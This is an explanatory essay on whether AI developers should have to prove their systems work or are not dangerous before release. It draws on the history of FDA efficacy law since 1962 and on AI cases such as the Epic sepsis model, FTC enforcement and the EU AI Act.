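# What AI developers should have to prove before release: that a system works, or that it is not dangerous

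## What American drug law has required since 1962

Before a company releases an AI system, a government could ask it to show either that the system works or that it is not dangerous. A system works if it does the job the company sells it for, in the setting where people will use it. It is not dangerous if it cannot cause, or help someone cause, some specified severe harm. The two claims require different evidence. A medical chatbot, for example, could pose no threat to national security and still give worthless advice.

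Developers of the most capable AI models, and most of the laws written for those models, have concentrated on showing that the models are not dangerous. Some critics of the industry want developers to prove that their systems work, and they point to medicines as a precedent. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is effective as well as safe. Whether this rule is a good pattern for AI depends partly on what it contains and why Congress adopted it.

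### The law before 1962

For the first three decades of federal drug regulation, the government bore the burden of proof, meaning that it had to produce the evidence and lost if the evidence was missing or unclear. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, as amended in 1912, officials could act against a false claim of healing only by showing that the seller meant to defraud.

In *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the FDA historian Junod describes the case of Banbar, a "cure" for diabetes whose ingredients included milk sugar and horsetail. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the FDA seized it in the mid-1930s, the proprietor produced thank-you letters from customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters to the death certificates of their writers, who had all died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on the market until the law changed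 in 1938.

A mass poisoning in 1937 led to a change in the law. A company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company had tested the product only for taste and colour, as the historian John Swann explains in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. More than 100 people died. The FDA could recall the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

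Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to send the FDA an application with evidence that its drug was safe under the conditions of use on the label. The company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

The 1938 Act did not explicitly require proof that a drug worked, though FDA staff sometimes read such a requirement into the word "safe". Junod quotes Ralph Smith, an official in the 1950s, who considered a drug unsafe if its potential to kill or injure was "not offset by the possibility of therapeutic benefit". The agency rejected many worthless cancer and diabetes products on that reasoning. This was an early version of what regulators now call the benefit-risk balance, a judgement that a product's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for a stated use. But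 officials applied this reading of "safe" selectively.

### Hearings about prices, and a drug that never reached the market

On 7 December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry's prices. His staff had found enormous markups on prescription drugs, and he thought patents were largely to blame. The companies answered that research was expensive. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later said this defence backfired because senators began to ask what the research consisted of. He recalled that companies had often given samples to doctors and collected letters saying that the patients had got along fine. A former medical director at the drug maker Squibb agreed that most research ends in failure, but complained that the companies "market so many of their failures".

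Kefauver introduced a bill in April 1961. The drug industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers fought it, and the White House did not back it. By early 1962 the bill had stalled.

Thalidomide revived the bill that became the 1962 law. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative, already on sale in dozens of countries, in the United States as Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. She thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research, and she returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her. Late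 in 1961 a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced a wave of severe limb defects in newborns to thalidomide.

Swann estimates that thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. The United States had about 17 cases. About seven involved drugs that parents had brought from abroad, and the rest came from Merrell's "investigation", in which more than 1,000 doctors gave the unapproved drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. Kefauver's staff leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page in July 1962. Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously in October, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

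A safety scare thus produced a rule about efficacy, meaning whether a product has the effect claimed for it, which a comparison with a control can show. (The term in American drug law is "effectiveness", which means the same here.) The rule fit the scare poorly, because Kelsey had held thalidomide back under the existing safety law, and the drug worked. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist at Johns Hopkins and a leading advocate of controlled trials, had tested it against placebo and found it effective and, as far as his trial could show, safe. The psychiatrist Healy (2013) reports that trial in *The Tragedy of Lou Lasagna* and concludes that nothing in the 1962 law made another thalidomide less likely.

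Healy is a fierce critic of the modern trial system, and his conclusion is right about the efficacy clause but too strong for the Act as a whole. The Act also abolished the automatic approval that Kelsey had had to forestall. It allowed the government to demand animal tests before human ones, limited investigators to patients under their own supervision, and required them, with some exceptions, to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent. Those provisions addressed what Merrell had done, while the efficacy clause addressed the worthless drugs that the hearings had uncovered. Thalidomide gave Congress the will to pass both at once, and Kelsey remembered that five or six years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away".

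### Why safety and efficacy belong together

Lasagna had made a better argument for the efficacy clause than the one from thalidomide in a 1956 review of sleeping pills sold without prescription. Companies already had to supply evidence on toxicity, and he wanted them to supply evidence of efficacy as well, since the two "cannot each be considered separately, in vacuo as it were".

Almost any drug will hurt somebody at some dose, so a reviewer who calls a drug safe means that its risks are acceptable given its benefit to the patient. Doctors would accept a rate of liver damage in a cure for a deadly infection that would be intolerable in a sleeping pill that works no better than a placebo. A reviewer therefore cannot judge whether a drug is safe without knowing its benefit.

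In a Senate report, Kefauver and four colleagues gave a different argument, which applies even to a drug with no side effects. They argued that a doctor who prescribes an ineffective drug is usually passing over an older one that works. Physicians had told the senators that they could not keep up with 400 new drugs a year, and that heavily advertised products were on the market for a long time before people generally discovered that they fell short. Banbar is a good example, because much of its danger came from patients giving up insulin.

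The senators' argument applies only when an effective alternative exists and users cannot tell the difference for themselves, and Lasagna's applies only when a product has harms worth weighing. Neither argument establishes how strong the proof must be, or that it must come before the first sale. Lasagna himself grew uneasy with what he had helped to build. Decades later, according to Healy, he said he now had to tell people that the controlled trial was "not the only way to truth". By the mid-1970s others were complaining of a "drug lag", a delay in new medicines that they blamed on the approval process.

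### Substantial evidence, clause by clause

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* obliged the government to refuse any drug application that lacked "substantial evidence" of the drug's effect. The statute defines the phrase as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by experts with the training and experience to evaluate the drug. The experts must be able to conclude from those investigations, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug will do what its maker claims when used as the label directs.

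In a controlled investigation, researchers compare patients who receive the drug with a control group of patients who do not. Without a control group, nobody can separate the drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway, the placebo effect, or the hopes of the doctor keeping the records. The model for such trials was a British study of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues published in 1948. There was too little of the drug for everyone, so assigning it at random was defensible, and doing so stopped doctors from steering their healthier patients towards the new treatment. Later trials often added double-blinding, in which neither patient nor doctor knows which treatment the patient is getting. Control groups spread slowly, and in 1951 one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had none.

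Congress did not define "well-controlled," so the FDA did in regulations issued in 1969 and 1970. Under these regulations, a study may compare a drug with a placebo, no treatment, another active drug, or the known past course of the disease. Uncontrolled studies do not count as evidence of effectiveness.

**Qualified experts.** The law requires "substantial" evidence, a weaker standard than the "preponderant" evidence Congress considered and dropped, which would have required most experts to agree. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit explained that "substantial" means the view of "a responsible body of qualified opinion". The Senate committee had expected experts to disagree about new drugs and did not want disagreement alone to sink a claim. It said a claim could fail if the investigations were inadequate or not well controlled, if the experts lacked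 the qualifications, or if nobody could fairly draw the conclusion from the data. A company therefore doesn't have to persuade most experts, but it does need adequate, well-controlled studies. The industry's negotiators seem to have noticed only that the standard required less agreement among experts. Junod cites an account in which the government's lawyer saw at once that the wording "gives us all kinds of power".

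**The effect claimed.** The company chooses what effect to claim for its drug and must then show that the drug has it. It does not have to show that the drug is better than others already on sale. In a trial, the outcome that investigators measure to test the claim is called an endpoint. Some endpoints, such as survival, matter to patients directly. A surrogate endpoint stands in for one that does. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, which was a surrogate for fewer heart attacks. Surrogates save years of waiting, but they can mislead. Tolbutamide, an early diabetes pill, lowered blood sugar, but according to Healy, a large independent trial later found that more patients died on it than on other treatments.

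The experts' conclusion covers only the use, dose and patients stated on the drug's label. A company that wants to add a use to the label needs evidence for that use. The reviewers therefore assess a short list of claims and do not have to judge everything a substance might do in a human body.

### Putting the old drugs to the new test

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that had already been approved. Companies had filed some 13,000 new drug applications since 1938, by the count in the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, and the drugs approved had been reviewed only for safety. After a two-year grace period, their makers would also need substantial evidence that the drugs worked. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to review these drugs. Thirty panels of experts rated every claim for every drug as "effective",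 "probably effective", "possibly effective", "ineffective" or "effective but". A sixth rating covered fixed combinations with no good reason to think that each ingredient helped.

The FDA eventually took more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations off the market. This does not give a failure rate, because the 13,000 are applications, not products on sale. Removal also did not necessarily mean that a product had failed a fair test. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief": they often had no protocol and almost never had a statistical plan. Healy maintains that the review removed many drugs that worked, because their makers chose not to pay for new trials. Whatever the number, the law makes such losses possible because it treats a drug that nobody has tested properly like one that has failed.

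Two court cases settled how strict that rule would be. The first concerned Panalba, a capsule combining two antibiotics, which the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. The review panels found it ineffective as a combination, and one of its two ingredients often caused rashes and liver trouble. Upjohn had no adequate controlled trials, but 23,000 doctors prescribed Panalba regularly, patients had taken more than 750 million doses, and Panalba and its sister products brought in over $30 million a year. In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit quoted Bradford Hill's remark that in therapeutics "there is no magical safety in numbers" and held that commercial success and wide acceptance by the profession are not, on their own, substantial evidence.

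The second case was closer. Lutrexin, a drug for women in premature labour, had won approval in 1952. The reviewers rated it "possibly effective", and nobody claimed it was unsafe. Its maker, Hynson, Westcott and Dunning, submitted published studies by well-qualified physicians, which a former medical director of the FDA called well controlled. The FDA's commissioner disagreed. He could not tell which patients in one study had been taking other medicines, and another did not explain how its patients were chosen. He withdrew approval without a hearing. The Fourth Circuit objected that no qualified expert had ever called the drug ineffective, and that the company should have had the chance to answer the criticisms.

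The Supreme Court ruled on the dispute in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), in an opinion by Justice Douglas. The general rule it set matters much more than the fate of Lutrexin. According to Lexplug's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. Case Brief*, an agency may refuse a full hearing to a company whose evidence does not, on its face, meet the agency's validly made standards. The FDA could therefore insist on controlled trials across the whole backlog without fighting over each drug in turn. Had the ruling gone the other way, the standard would have remained law, but every company with a doubtful product could have kept selling it for years by demanding a hearing.

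### How many trials

The 1962 definition uses the plural "investigations", and in its 1969 regulations the FDA asked the makers of older drugs for at least two positive studies. Two studies became the general expectation for new drugs as well.

A second trial reduces the risk that an ineffective drug will appear to work. By the usual convention, a trial of a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit through luck, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two independent trials will both show one is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

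In 1997 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as data on a related disease, knowledge of how the drug acts in the body, or results from similar drugs. The agency used this authority often, and most cancer drug approvals came to be based on single trials.

In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who headed its centre for biological products, described a route to approval for treatments tailored to very few patients, where randomised trials may not be feasible. Makary also announced a much wider change in an interview with the health news outlet STAT, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) formally stated that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, previously the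 exception, would now be the default. Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial makes a chance result less likely, but reply that this matters most when companies test inert substances, whereas modern developers usually know a good deal about what a drug does before the trial begins. They add that even four trials prove little if all four compare the drug with an outdated treatment. The FDA would still ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is a surrogate, or the first trial has some defect.

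The strength of their reply depends on how many of the drugs entering trials actually work. In an invented example, 1,000 drugs enter trials, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. One trial each yields 80 true successes and about 22 false ones, so more than a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. If each drug must pass two trials, that share falls below 1%. If half of the candidates work, the share is only about 3% after a single trial. The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 takes this into account. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that, according to the draft, the usual threshold may be too lax where a drug was unlikely to work. In the draft, the FDA also allows a looser threshold where earlier evidence is strong, and prefers endpoints that matter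 directly to patients over surrogates.

Not everyone trusts the FDA to draw these distinctions well. Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law at Ohio State University, pointed out in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that critics already thought the agency relied on single trials too often. Legal experts also told STAT that the FDA may not be free to drop the two-trial standard altogether. Makary and Prasad have since left office, and in August 2026 the guidance was still a draft, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The statute has not changed, and companies must still submit at least one adequate and well-controlled study whether or not the FDA requires a second.

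### Three questions that are easy to run together

"An FDA for AI" can mean several things, because drug law answers three independent questions: what must be proved, who must prove it, and what happens when the evidence is missing. Congress changed the answers at different times.

| Law | What must be proved | Who must prove it | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act, as amended in 1912 | That the seller of a false cure meant to defraud | The government | The product stays on sale |
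| 1938 Act | That the drug is safe for its labelled use | The company | The company may sell unless the FDA objects in time |
| 1962 amendments | That the drug is safe and effective for its labelled use | The company | The company may not sell |

The 1962 law changed the first and third answers but not the second. Congress could have made either change without the other. It could have required proof of efficacy and kept the 60-day clock, or required proof only of safety and made every company wait for explicit approval. The third answer mattered a great deal in the cases of Panalba and Lutrexin. The FDA had only to point out that nobody had shown, by the required kind of study, that either drug worked, and did not have to demonstrate that it was useless.

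The same questions arise for AI, but the answer to the first is different. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, its developer typically runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something severely harmful, or help a person do it, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Drug companies also sometimes run trials to rule out a particular harm, but an ordinary drug trial looks for an effect the company hopes to find, and a weak or careless trial is likely to miss it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer hopes to find nothing, so a weak or careless test can produce the result it wants. The evaluation also does not test whether the model does the job people will pay for.

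## The case for requiring proof that an AI system works

Critics of the AI industry have adopted Lasagna's argument about sleeping pills, that nobody can call a product's risks acceptable without knowing what good it does. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) presents their case most fully. The institute, a research group that wants much stricter control of large technology companies, had brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to ask what AI policy could learn from drug regulation.

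The AI Now Institute says that evidence of the benefits of AI systems is missing. Policymakers have focused on what AI could do wrong and have seldom checked whether it does what its makers say. AI companies favour red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but even thorough red teaming does not show whether the product is useful.

If software that ranks job applicants tends to mark down older ones, an employer who believes it finds good workers will reduce the bias where possible and weigh the rest against the benefit. But if the software finds good workers no more often than random selection would, it has no benefit that could justify any bias. A regulator who tests only for bias cannot tell whether the benefit exists.

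AI Now would make developers explain how a system works, what problem it addresses, what benefits it brings and where it fails. It also wants measures of efficacy to count benefits to society, not mainly profit or growth. This goes further than drug law, which lets a company choose the effect it claims and doesn't require it to show that society is better off. AI Now admits that noneconomic benefits have been hard to measure in other fields, such as verifying cuts in carbon emissions. A rule requiring developers to prove their own claims would be easier to enforce and closer to drug law.

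AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and it concedes that drugs are easier to regulate than AI. A drug is a fixed object, while developers keep updating AI systems, and one AI product may contain parts from several companies. The FDA can also rely on doctors and insurers to refuse a bad drug, but few people are in a position to refuse a bad AI system. AI Now warns that requiring proof could threaten some uses of AI, because nobody yet has the methods to confirm their supposed benefits. The 1962 law posed the same threat to old drugs that nobody had tested properly.

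### Four ways for a system to fail

The computer scientist Deborah Raji, one of the experts AI Now consulted, had already argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) that researchers, journalists and officials tend to debate whether an AI system is fair or respects human values while taking for granted that it works. She and her three co-authors collected cases in which systems did not work and sorted the failures into four classes. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a survey of the science written for governments, later applied the same classes to general-purpose AI.

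Some tasks are impossible in concept, like reading a person's criminal tendencies from a photograph of their face, or impossible in practice because nobody has the necessary data. More engineering does not help in either case.

Engineering failures are mistakes in design or implementation, including missing safety features. In one well-known example, a model meant to predict which patients would return to hospital learned that people with asthma were at lower risk. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment kept them well. A hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed care could have withdrawn the treatment that was protecting these patients.

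Other systems fail only after deployment, under conditions their developers did not test. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use to decide whom to detain before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so courts there detained too many people.

The last class is communication failures, in which the developer or seller overstates or misdescribes what the system can do and the buyer uses it for something it cannot handle. The interim report on advanced AI treats these as a root cause of many of the other failures, since people who misunderstand a model's abilities will deploy it where it is unsuitable.

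Raji and her co-authors looked specifically for failures, so their work does not establish how often AI systems fail. But their classes of failure show why one kind of test would not be enough. A careful laboratory trial can expose an engineering mistake and still miss a failure that depends on the courthouse or hospital where people use the system.

### Predictions about people

The critics' most detailed evidence concerns software that predicts what individuals will do. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines what it calls predictive optimization, in which a machine-learning model predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. One example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The definition excludes programs that apply fixed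 rules to welfare claims and programs that predict which districts will have the most crime.

Wang and colleagues drew up a list of 47 possible examples of predictive optimization from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight that were important, still in use and reasonably well documented. The vendors typically claimed that their tools were accurate, treated groups fairly and saved staff time. When Wang and colleagues say that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", they mean that the tools do not live up to those claims. They leave aside larger objections, such as whether courts should detain people before trial at all.

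One problem is that the thing an institution cares about is often impossible to observe, so the developer trains the model to predict something else. Wang and colleagues list the substitutions:

| Tool | What the institution wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if a court releases a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
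| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being mistreated | A foster-care placement or several referrals within two years |
| Optum ImpactPro | How ill a patient is | What the patient's care will cost |
| Upstart | Whether a borrower is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary |

The right-hand column lists surrogate endpoints, which can mislead here as they did with tolbutamide. Sick people with poor access to doctors have low medical bills, so a model that predicts cost will rate them as healthier than they are. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as who commits crimes.

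Even a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college's software may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not keep her if she is leaving to move to another city. A court that sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. The college or court would need a controlled trial, not just a measure of predictive accuracy, to find out whether the software helps.

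Some economists reply that many decisions need only a prediction. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues discuss, taking an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no case among those they studied where a prediction alone was enough to identify the best course of action. But that is a stricter standard than drug companies face, since they need only show that their product beats the control. A prediction could improve on what a court or college does now without leading to the best decision.

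The evidence on that narrower comparison is thin and not encouraging. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. A court that pays for COMPAS therefore gets little it could not work out by hand, though we can't tell from this whether COMPAS does better or worse than judges.

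Wang and colleagues identified seven such flaws and checked each of the eight tools for each flaw, making 56 combinations. They report evidence in every one, but in 34 they rate it as partial or circumstantial, meaning that it comes from a closely related tool or from their own analysis. They attribute many of these gaps to vendors' secrecy. They propose reversing the burden of proof, so that an institution may not use such a system until its developer has dealt with each of the seven objections. Critics would then no longer have to expose the same faults in one product after another. Wang and colleagues would ask less of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday, because the stakes are low.

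A tool can fall short of its vendor's claims and still be better than the human decisions it replaces, which Wang and colleagues agree are noisy, costly and often biased. If a developer claims 90% accuracy and the tool achieves 70%, the claim is false, but an institution whose staff manage only 60% might still want the tool. The drug-law standard would let the developer sell it with an accurate label. The rule that Wang and colleagues propose would also make the developer answer for the tool's fairness and for whether people can contest its decisions.

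### The Epic sepsis model

A vendor's figures can be far from a buyer's experience, as one hospital system found when it checked a product it already had. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that kills quickly unless doctors treat it early. In 2017 Epic, one of the largest suppliers of electronic health records in the United States, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model over the next five years.

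Epic described the model's accuracy with a common measure, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Wang and colleagues report that Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on their own hospital's patients. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, looked at 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. For the alerts they used a score of 6 or more, which was within the range Epic recommended. Their published totals give the following breakdown:

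| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had also noticed, without its help, many of the 843 cases it caught. It flagged only 183 patients, or 7% of all those with sepsis, whom doctors had failed to treat with antibiotics in time.

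That last figure comes closest to measuring how much the product adds to the care patients already get, which is what a hospital wants to know. The AUC does not measure this at all. Even if the model had reached an AUC of 0.83 in Michigan, a hospital would still not have known whether the alerts saved lives, because neither Epic's figures nor Wong's came from comparing patients treated with the alerts to patients treated without them.

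The study covered a single hospital system, and Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local conditions, as a hospital should before use. But after the study and a series of news reports, the company stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model's definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it.

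Supporters of a proof requirement can fairly say that independent testing before release would probably have exposed the gap in 2017 rather than 2021. But Epic's remedy, training the model on each hospital's own records, makes such a requirement harder to carry out. A drug that worked in trials in Boston will generally work in Houston, whereas a sepsis model trained this way differs slightly between hospitals. A single approval before the first sale could not show that every version works, so a regulator would also need evidence from each hospital.

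### Systems with no stated purpose

Unlike the sepsis model, general-purpose models, such as the ones behind today's chatbots, have no clearly defined task. The AI Now Institute concedes that their makers are much less likely to make specific, testable claims about them. It thinks FDA-style review fits best for products built for a particular use. For the underlying model, whose uses nobody can list in advance, it suggests drawing on the rules that protect the financial system from collapse. At a minimum, it would require developers to document how they built the model and what data they trained it on.

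Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that the lack of a defined purpose is a reason not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI, the stated aim of several AI companies, usually means a system that can match or surpass people at most kinds of thinking. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. Nobody has specified what AGI must do or where, so its testers have no equivalent of the load a bridge is designed to carry. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined and well-scoped systems" instead. Most of their paper traces the ambition to build AGI to the eugenics movement, but the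 argument about testing does not depend on that history.

The argument is weaker against AGI projects that do define their goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that people use the term "AGI" in many different ways, and that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres may be treating it as more uniform than it is. A company that defined AGI by a list of jobs could test its system on those jobs. Testers can also check a model for one specified harm without knowing what people will use it for, as developers of frontier models do. But they cannot show that the model is safe in general, and they cannot show that it works until somebody has said what it is for.

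Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who also took part in AI Now's discussions, has explained what such a statement of purpose would need to contain. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, meaning a description of the conditions under which a system is meant to behave properly. For a car, it might specify motorways, daylight and dry weather. Engineers can then list what could go wrong in those conditions and estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is. They could never complete that list for a general model with no such limits.

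The conditions matter especially for software because of how it fails. Machine parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, so a manufacturer can estimate how long a valve will last. Software does not wear out, but a fault in its design causes failures whenever certain circumstances arise and otherwise stays hidden. A long record of working well in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the software will work in another.

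Khlaaf also warns against equating "works as intended" with "safe". A cruise control that holds the speed the driver set is working as intended, but it can still carry the car into a pedestrian. Safety engineers therefore ask what harm a system could do even when it meets its specification. Her argument supports requiring developers to prove both that a system works and that it is safe.

A proof requirement could push companies to be more specific, as the 1962 law did when it tied approval to the uses on the label. Trail of Bits, the security firm where Khlaaf then worked, told a US government agency in its *ToB NTIA Comments* that auditors can hold a developer only to claims it has already specified. But naming a use does not remove the difficulty. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) note in *What's Your Context* that companies already put general-purpose models into clinical assistants and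 self-driving cars, where the models can be too complex for safety methods designed around one context.

### Laws that already ask for something similar

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long required American companies to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim about a product in an advertisement before they publish it. The AI Now Institute points out that the FTC can use this requirement to make AI companies back up what they say about their products.

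The FTC has acted several times against companies that it said lacked evidence for their claims about AI products. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on ordinary writing, little better than guessing, because its model had been trained to classify only academic text. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

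Both cases depended on whether the company had evidence, not on whether its product had injured anyone, so the FTC's rule does require something like proof of efficacy. Unlike drug law, it lets a company start selling without approval, and the company loses only if the FTC investigates and shows that the evidence was missing. The rule also covers only the claims a company chooses to make. A vendor that promises a 98% accurate detector has to be able to prove it, but a phrase like "a helpful assistant for work and life" promises almost nothing that could turn out to be false.

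The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and medical devices. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" for their purpose and maintain it throughout their lives. The instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. Article 9 also requires providers to test the systems before putting them on the market, using measures and thresholds set beforehand. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, which is close to what Khlaaf asks for.

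None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July delayed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

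Even then, the European duties will be weaker than the American drug standard. The Act does not define an appropriate level of accuracy, and for most of the listed uses the provider checks its own compliance. A provider must report how accurate its system is, but does not have to show that using it makes anyone better off. Epic could have satisfied such a rule by publishing its AUC, if the figure was accurate and came from hospitals like its customers'.

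### Can buyers find out for themselves?

The people who pay for a tool have every reason to notice if it does not work. A hospital employs statisticians, and a bank can count its bad loans. Either can run a pilot, write a performance target into the contract, or cancel the contract. A customer exposed the sepsis model's poor performance. A government that required proof before every sale would duplicate work that buyers can do better, because they can test the tool where they plan to use it.

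The Epic case also shows how slowly this can happen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and four years passed between its release and the Michigan study. Each hospital had to find out for itself what all of them could have learned from one published trial. A hospital that runs a careful study pays the whole cost while every other customer shares the benefit, so most will wait for someone else to do it.

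Some buyers cannot learn from experience whether an AI system works. An employer sees how the people it hired turned out but not how the rejected applicants would have done, and a lender learns whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it turned away would have. A tool that rejects good candidates at random may therefore look satisfactory to the company using it. The company may also not mind much if the tool chooses badly. Wang and colleagues observe that hiring software lets companies turn away hundreds of applicants "with an air of impartiality", and inaccurate software does this too.

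The critics' main reply is that the buyer is often not the person who suffers when the tool fails. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of a system, which are the organisations that buy it, from the people they use it on. Employers, police forces, banks and welfare offices are users. Job applicants, suspects, borrowers and claimants have no part in the purchase, and often do not know that an AI system is involved. In the Netherlands, the authorities used an algorithm from 2013 to look for welfare fraud, and it wrongly accused some 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data that the parents could not challenge, and some families fell deeply into debt. The scandal eventually brought down the Dutch government, but a contract between the state and a software supplier would not have protected those families.

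Doctors help patients choose medicines and have a professional duty to those patients, but a company that buys hiring software has no comparable duty to its job applicants.

The case for requiring proof is weaker for AI products whose users can easily judge the results. Someone who pays for a chatbot to tidy up emails or write computer code is both the buyer and the person affected, and can usually tell within a day or two whether it helps, so a government would add little by requiring a trial first. The case is stronger when the same person asks the chatbot about a lump on their body or the terms of a lease, because a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. In 1962, senators had a similar worry about doctors' ability to judge heavily advertised drugs.

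## The case for testing frontier models for hazards

Customers can see whether a chatbot improves their emails, but they can't tell whether the same model would help a stranger break into a water company's computers, and they have little reason to find out. People who want governments to put hazards first argue that customers will judge a model's usefulness without any law, but that nobody will test whether it helps with such attacks unless required to.

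Proponents of hazard testing are concerned about harms that would fall mostly on people who had nothing to do with the product. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) defines a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A patient who takes a new drug accepts its risks for the chance of getting better, but people who lose their water supply in a cyberattack never agreed to the risk and get nothing in return. The developer may also be unable to compensate them, since the damage could exceed the company's assets.

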